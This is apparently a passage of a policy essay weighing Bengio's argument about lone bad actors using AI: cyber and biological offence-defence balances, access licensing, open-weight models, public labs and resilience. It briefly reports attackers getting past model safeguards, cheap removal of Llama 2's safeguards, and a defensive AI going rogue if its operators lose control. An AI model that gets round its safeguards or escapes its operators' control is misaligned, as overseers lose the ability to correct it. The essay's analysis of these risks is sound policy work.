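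In the FAQ, Bengio says he is most concerned about a sudden jump, in which somebody finds a better algorithm, scales it up with the huge computing resources that already exist, and gets an AI far ahead of all others. Until the rest catch up, no defender has anything comparable. But the people with those resources are mostly the well-funded organisations that LeCun is counting on. A sudden jump helps a lone attacker only if they work inside such an organisation, steal the system or get access before anyone recognises the danger. This scenario is a better argument for strict rules inside leading laboratories, a conclusion Bengio also draws from it, than for the claim that an outsider will overtake them.

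### The balance in computer security

Whether an attacker has the advantage depends on the offence-defence balance, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines as how much each side has to invest to win. The paper cites Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), who found that when both sides invest more in computer security, the extra investment can favour the defenders beyond some point. If a program has a limited number of flaws, defenders who search hard enough can fix them all, leaving none for an attacker to find even with better tools. However, the paper also cites Lohn (2025), who expects AI to produce more software, and more complex software, for people to defend.

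The first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found the balance between cyberattackers and defenders unclear. An attacker may need only one critical flaw, while defenders must patch every flaw to guarantee security. But an attack commonly takes several steps, and defenders may notice any of them. In a competition held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the artificial flaws in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%. An attacker with the same system could presumably find some of the flaws it failed to patch.

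*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) set attacking and defending AI agents against each other. Attacks with several stages did not reliably finish within the 15 minutes allowed, and defending agents often dealt with weaknesses faster. When defenders also had to keep their services running, there was no significant difference between their success rate and the rate at which attackers got in. The paper concludes that attackers do not inevitably have the advantage. But 15 minutes is short compared with AISI's network test, where GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked for more than 15 hours and no defenders responded.

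LeCun's reply also assumes that the good people's money and AI reach the places that need protecting. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points to "trailing-edge" organisations, which have little money and old computer systems. AI strengthens their attackers, but these organisations can't put AI defences to use. A whole country could end up in the same position if another state's export rules cut its defenders off from the best models.

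Even a well-funded organisation may have to introduce AI defences slowly. The International AI Safety Report notes that AI tools have no standard quality checks, which makes them hard to adopt in critical sectors where a failure would be serious. Attackers can try again when a tool fails. So we can't infer much about the safety of a hospital or a water company from the strength of the best defender, and an attacker who wants to kill people would probably attack one of those rather than a well-defended technology firm.

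Governments could reduce these weaknesses by paying for better defences at hospitals, and developers could help by giving defenders new models before anyone else. So far, according to the same report, AI has mostly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger. On this evidence, Bengio has shown that superior AI does not guarantee a successful defence against cyberattack, but he has not shown that the attacker would usually win.

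### The balance in biology

Bengio's case is stronger for biology, though it rests more on reasoning than on experiments. A company can send a software patch to millions of computers in a day, but people have to test, manufacture and administer a vaccine for a new pathogen while the disease spreads. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only a few days in 2020. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome, but American regulators did not authorise it until December.

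Defenders can act before an attack, because the attacker must first obtain materials and make the pathogen. The failures in the 2025 laboratory trial suggest how hard that can be for a novice. In the FAQ, Bengio suggests making it harder for people to order synthetic biology products unless they have registered as trusted humans, and using AI to detect pathogens. Measures like these could help defenders a great deal, but only if they are already in place. If they fail, the defenders' better AI may come too late to save many people, even if it prevents extinction.

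### A superintelligent guardian

One reader of the 2023 essay argued that a superintelligence aligned with humanity would remove the threat. If it were far enough ahead of everyone else, it could presumably detect a rogue AI early and stop it, whatever weapon the attacker had chosen. The danger would then lie mainly in the period before such a system existed, when aligned AIs were too weak or too poorly coordinated to provide global security. During that period, aligned AIs might even build a rogue AI because a human asked them to.

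That period could be long. The same reader suggested that complicated human values may be hard to preserve in an AI that keeps improving itself, while somebody building a rogue AI can choose whatever values are easiest to preserve. A dangerous superintelligence might therefore be possible before a safe one.

Bengio and colleagues partly accept the idea of a guardian. They write that a safe superintelligent agent may be necessary to defend humanity against a rogue one, because treaties and regulations can't remove the risk entirely. But they would first use Scientist AI to find out whether anyone can build such an agent safely. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio also warns that a defensive AI could become rogue if its operators lost control of it, or if one of them took control without authority. Alignment would deal with the first of these dangers but not the second, in which a single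 bad actor would control the most powerful system in the world.

To stop every rogue AI, a guardian AI might have to prevent people from building or running certain systems. Another reader of the essay pointed out that if people regard any AI that shuts down open-source development as misaligned, an aligned superintelligence could not do so without first persuading them. Society would still have to decide who may have access to dangerous AI, and the guardian would enforce that decision.

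## Restricting access and what it costs

Because defences may fail, Bengio also wants governments to keep dangerous AI away from malicious people in the first place. In July 2023, Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that an AI can cause major harm only under certain conditions. He grouped these into four points where governments can intervene, and each attacks a different premise of the single bad actor argument:

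| Point of intervention | Measures Bengio proposed | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Access | License the companies and people who work with highly capable systems | Access |
| Misalignment | Require independent audits and ban powerful systems that are not convincingly safe | Execution |
| Raw intellectual power | Register models trained with more than a set amount of computing; monitor advanced algorithms and sensitive data | Capability |
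| Scope of actions | Limit what an AI can do through the internet or specialised tools; tighten controls on biotechnology | Failed defences |

Audits for misalignment help against a malicious user only if they check whether the AI respects society's values as well as its operator's wishes. Bengio asks for both checks. None of the four points reduces the number of people who want mass destruction.

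### Who may use a dangerous AI

Bengio compares access to AI with flying passenger jets or holding a national security clearance. Few people are allowed to do either, and they are chosen for their skill, trustworthiness and integrity. He says this considerably reduces the chance of accidents, but it protects less well against malice. In 2015, a licensed Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

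One remedy is to require more than one person's consent. In his FAQ, Bengio suggests that a committee should decide what to ask a new and far superior AI in its first tests, similar to how people handle nuclear bombs. Suppose one insider in 1,000 would give a catastrophic order. If three independently chosen insiders had to agree, the chance that all three were willing would be one in a billion. A leader who fills the committee with loyal followers removes most of that protection.

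Under the Senate proposals, only licensed people and organisations could obtain the source code and weights of models above a certain level of ability. The FAQ also recommends that developers keep some important engineering tricks secret. Bengio would restrict only superhuman AI that is not demonstrably safe. For this rule to stop the genocidal human, "safe" would have to mean safe even when a user tries to misuse the AI, which is much harder to show than good behaviour with ordinary customers.

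*Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), prepared for a Senate forum that December, would require a company to show that a potentially catastrophic system will be safe before fully training it, as a drug company does for a new drug. Since nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before it exists, regulators would use the amount of computing as a rough guide. They would also hold a one-way off-switch, but they couldn't use it on copies of open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

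### The open-weight dispute

Developers can repair a closed model but not the published copies of an open one, and Bengio adds in his 2024 essay that attackers can find weaknesses in an open model more easily. Closed models also have many weaknesses. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

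Bengio's December statement also says that removing the safeguards from Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, costs only a few hundred dollars. He adds that governments know where uranium is but would have no way to locate every copy of a published model. Limits on computing power would also be less effective, because someone who starts from a published model needs much less computing power to build a dangerous one.

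Bengio wants a regulator, not a company's chief executive, to decide whether a powerful model can be released openly. He compares releasing a dangerous model to publishing the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. In 2024, he still thought open release was plausibly doing more good than harm to safety, because academics could study the models and the models did not yet seem capable of causing a catastrophe. Open models have become far more capable since then, so this may no longer be true.

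Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) argues for openness with examples of people whose needs could not have been met by paying for access to a closed model. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa use phones to diagnose diseased cassava leaves where there is no signal. Mozilla also found that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a general index, at 60% of the price.

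Openness can help defenders as well, as Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan discuss in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* For years, anybody could download tools that find software flaws on a scale no human can match. Defenders benefited greatly, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

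Outsiders can also examine an open model without its maker's permission, but they can't examine everything about it. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla reviewed included the training data details that the standard definition of open source requires.

Many of Mozilla's examples fall outside what Bengio wants to restrict. In the FAQ, he describes specialised systems as much safer than general ones, because they have no broad understanding of the world and people are unlikely to lose control of them. But specialised systems can still be misused. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have a high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open source. Of 375 tools surveyed, only 3% had any safeguards. A rule that applied only to large general models would not cover these tools.

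Supporters of openness also hope it will prevent a few companies from becoming too powerful. Bengio agrees that concentrated power is a danger, but he doubts that publishing weights removes it, since very few organisations will be able to afford to train the most advanced systems. He would give trusted researchers controlled access to the code, with technical measures to stop them from taking it with them.

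### Public laboratories

Bengio would prefer international organisations to control the most powerful AI. In June 2023 he imagined a combination of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and CERN, the physics laboratory that European states run together. It would enforce rules and develop safe AI systems to help fight rogue ones, without publishing the safe systems' code or weights. Governments would watch for secret projects in other countries and punish them.

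States may be reluctant to agree to this, but in February 2026 Bengio told Transformer that an agreement is in their rational interest because each wants the others to follow rules, as they did with nuclear weapons.

By September 2023, Bengio had developed the research half of this idea into a proposed network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies. In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, he calls it a "plan B" in case regulation isn't foolproof. Governments would provide most of the money but would not run the laboratories, whose only mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AI.

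In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio argues that defenders should work in secret, because bad actors who could read about a defence could design an attack that gets round it. Bad actors would also build their own AI from the latest published research, so defenders can stay ahead only if they keep some advances to themselves.

Bengio wants a network of several laboratories, partly because different groups try different ideas and make faster progress if they share their results. If one laboratory creates a rogue AI, or if its country stops being a democracy, the others will have AI of similar strength. Investors would push a commercial laboratory to withhold discoveries and spend too little on safety, and a single government might want to use the AI against its rivals or its own opponents. The network's rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance.

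Sharing the secrets among more laboratories makes it less likely that one of them will dominate the world, but more likely that a terrorist will obtain a copy, because each laboratory is another place to steal from. Bengio does not discuss this drawback in the article. If each laboratory had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year, five independent laboratories would have an almost 10% chance of at least one.

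### When the bad actor has a licence

Restricting access reduces the number of possible bad actors, but it gives each person who still has access more power over everyone else. One of them may be the single bad actor, even if that person doesn't want mass death. Somebody who wants to rule a country, or the world, has a much stronger reason to seek a top job at an AI laboratory than somebody who wants to kill strangers.

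Bengio has acknowledged from the start that restricting access to AI could concentrate power. In the Senate, he asked how governments could regulate access without giving that power to "a few unelected individuals" or large companies. Two months later, he wrote that licensing and limits on open-source distribution could harm democracy, because the people who control the few permitted laboratories "may wield dangerously excessive power". In 2026, he told Transformer that such questions, including how politicians might use AI against their opponents, still get less attention than they deserve.

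Bengio's remedy is to share control. Laboratory boards would include independent academics and representatives of civil society and other countries. A substantial fraction of licensed organisations would have to spread the benefits of their AI, in return for public funding or under some other public obligation. In 2024, he also suggested forcing companies to accept outside stakeholders on their boards.

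This would help against a rogue employee, and against a chief executive whose colleagues are willing and able to refuse. It would help less against a government, because even a legally independent laboratory has its computers and staff in a country whose leader commands the police. Other laboratories could resist a captured one only if their AI were about as strong. In the scenario that worries Bengio most, one laboratory makes a sudden advance, and its leaders could then stop sharing.

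Restricting access to dangerous AI makes mass murder by an outsider less likely, but it makes a seizure of power by an insider more dangerous. Shared governance is therefore necessary, but the institutions Bengio proposes can only reduce that danger, not eliminate it. For now, hardly anyone is trying to reduce it this way, since private companies still build the most capable models.

### Changing people or watching them

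If governments can't keep a dangerous technology away from people, they could try to make fewer people want to misuse it. In the May 2023 essay, Bengio proposes reducing the number of genocidal humans by relieving the misery and injustice that feed anger. He calls for enough food and health care for everyone, much less wealth inequality, and worldwide mental health care that diagnoses and treats illness early. He also wants schools everywhere to strengthen children's compassion, rationality and critical thinking.

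These reforms would be worthwhile anyway, but they may do little to reduce this risk. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers technologies that would let an average person kill at least a million people. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer badly for it. He estimates that halving their number might reduce the risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%.

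Nobody knows how destructive the technology will be. Bostrom treats it as roughly equally likely that one person could kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, a range of about four factors of ten. Halving the number of attackers matters only if the full number would devastate civilisation and half of them would not, which requires the technology's power to fall within one particular factor of two. A factor of two is about 0.3 of a factor of ten, so this happens in roughly 0.3 / 4, or 7.5%, of cases. Bostrom's estimate applies to a technology that many people can use. When access is so limited that even one attempt is unlikely, halving the number of willing people nearly halves the risk.

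Bostrom pictures inventions as balls that humanity draws from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one that by default destroys the civilisation that draws it. As an example, he imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not keep the secret for long or remove the materials, and a few people would destroy cities.

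Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some want destruction. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade. He doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

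Like Bengio's argument, the hypothesis assumes that somebody will be willing to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom concludes that only extremely effective preventive policing could protect the world from every technology of this kind. As an illustration, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around the neck, and AI analyses the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. He also warns that it could protect despots from rebellion, and he does not say whether the benefits would outweigh the dangers.

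Bengio rejects "a global dictatorship with second-by-second surveillance of every citizen" as a way to prevent an AI catastrophe. He cites Bostrom's paper for the idea, although Bostrom does not recommend a dictatorship. The current text of Bengio's essay adds that this would not even work, because such a government would focus on keeping power rather than preventing a catastrophe. A copy from May 2023 lacks that sentence, so Bengio evidently strengthened his position later.

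The added argument is only partly convincing. A dictator may well take reckless risks with the government's own AI, but has strong reasons to stop a private citizen from building a weapon that could kill millions. The argument therefore doesn't show that surveillance would fail to stop the genocidal human.

In the FAQ, Bengio prefers targeted monitoring and points out that democracies already regulate weapons and watch large flows of money. This is a good alternative as long as dangerous AI needs big data centres and rare chips, which inspectors can find. If dangerous AI could run on an ordinary computer, monitoring would have to cover everybody who owns one.

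### How long restrictions can last

Current American rules restrict access very little. According to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require frameworks, with incidents reported within 72 hours. Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). None of these measures determines who may use a model or whether a company may publish its weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

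Even strict limits on access to the leading models might not work for long, because open models soon catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date when an open model reached a given score with the date when a closed model first reached it. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla puts the usual gap at about four months.

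The gap is wider in computer security. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model matches closed models from six to seven months earlier. If this lag continues, by about mid-2027 anyone with suitable hardware could run a model as good at hacking as those that defeated AISI's hardest network.

Keeping weights secret doesn't fully prevent others from copying a model's abilities either. A developer with ordinary paid access may be able to train a new model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that an unnamed American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors. To prevent distillation, a company has to detect suspicious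 customers or sell less access, and selling less access also hurts honest users.

The falling cost of training is a further problem. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, after ten years a regulator would have to watch projects about a thousand times smaller than at the start. Bengio accepts that thresholds must change as training becomes more efficient. In 2024, he discussed chips that would run only code approved by an authority both sides had chosen, which is feasible because few companies make the most advanced chips. He conceded that this could fail if training became many orders of magnitude cheaper, and that it wouldn't protect weights that somebody had already stolen.

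### Preparing for wider access

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should prioritize resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that nuclear controls were enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas AI has no equivalent material. Restrictions might gain a few months. Longer delays would require limits on open weights and even on paid access to closed models, with governments deciding what people may publish. They expect such powers to grow with each new technology. They note that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software, which later became the foundation of online banking and commerce.

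They would instead pay experts to find flaws in software and use AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids. To guard against biological attacks, they recommend better screening of synthetic DNA orders, as Bengio does, and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These measures work regardless of where the attacker got the AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called resilience the most neglected defence and said it "must become central". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

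*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that policy concentrated on changing how developers build and release AI, and that society must also adapt. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to societal resilience.

Bengio does not oppose any of this. He asked the Senate for investment in countermeasures, and IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026) notes that the safety report he chairs gives resilience a critical role. The dispute is about what to do first, and whether a delay justifies the loss of liberty. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that limiting access might help in the short run, and that resilience requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to act together, which the US government does badly.

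The value of a delay depends on what defenders can finish before it ends. In six months they can find and fix many flaws in a widely used program, but a poor hospital can't replace its old computers and a country can't build vaccine factories. Restricting access therefore helps least in biology, where Bengio's case that attackers would have the advantage is strongest, unless governments have already started on the slower projects.
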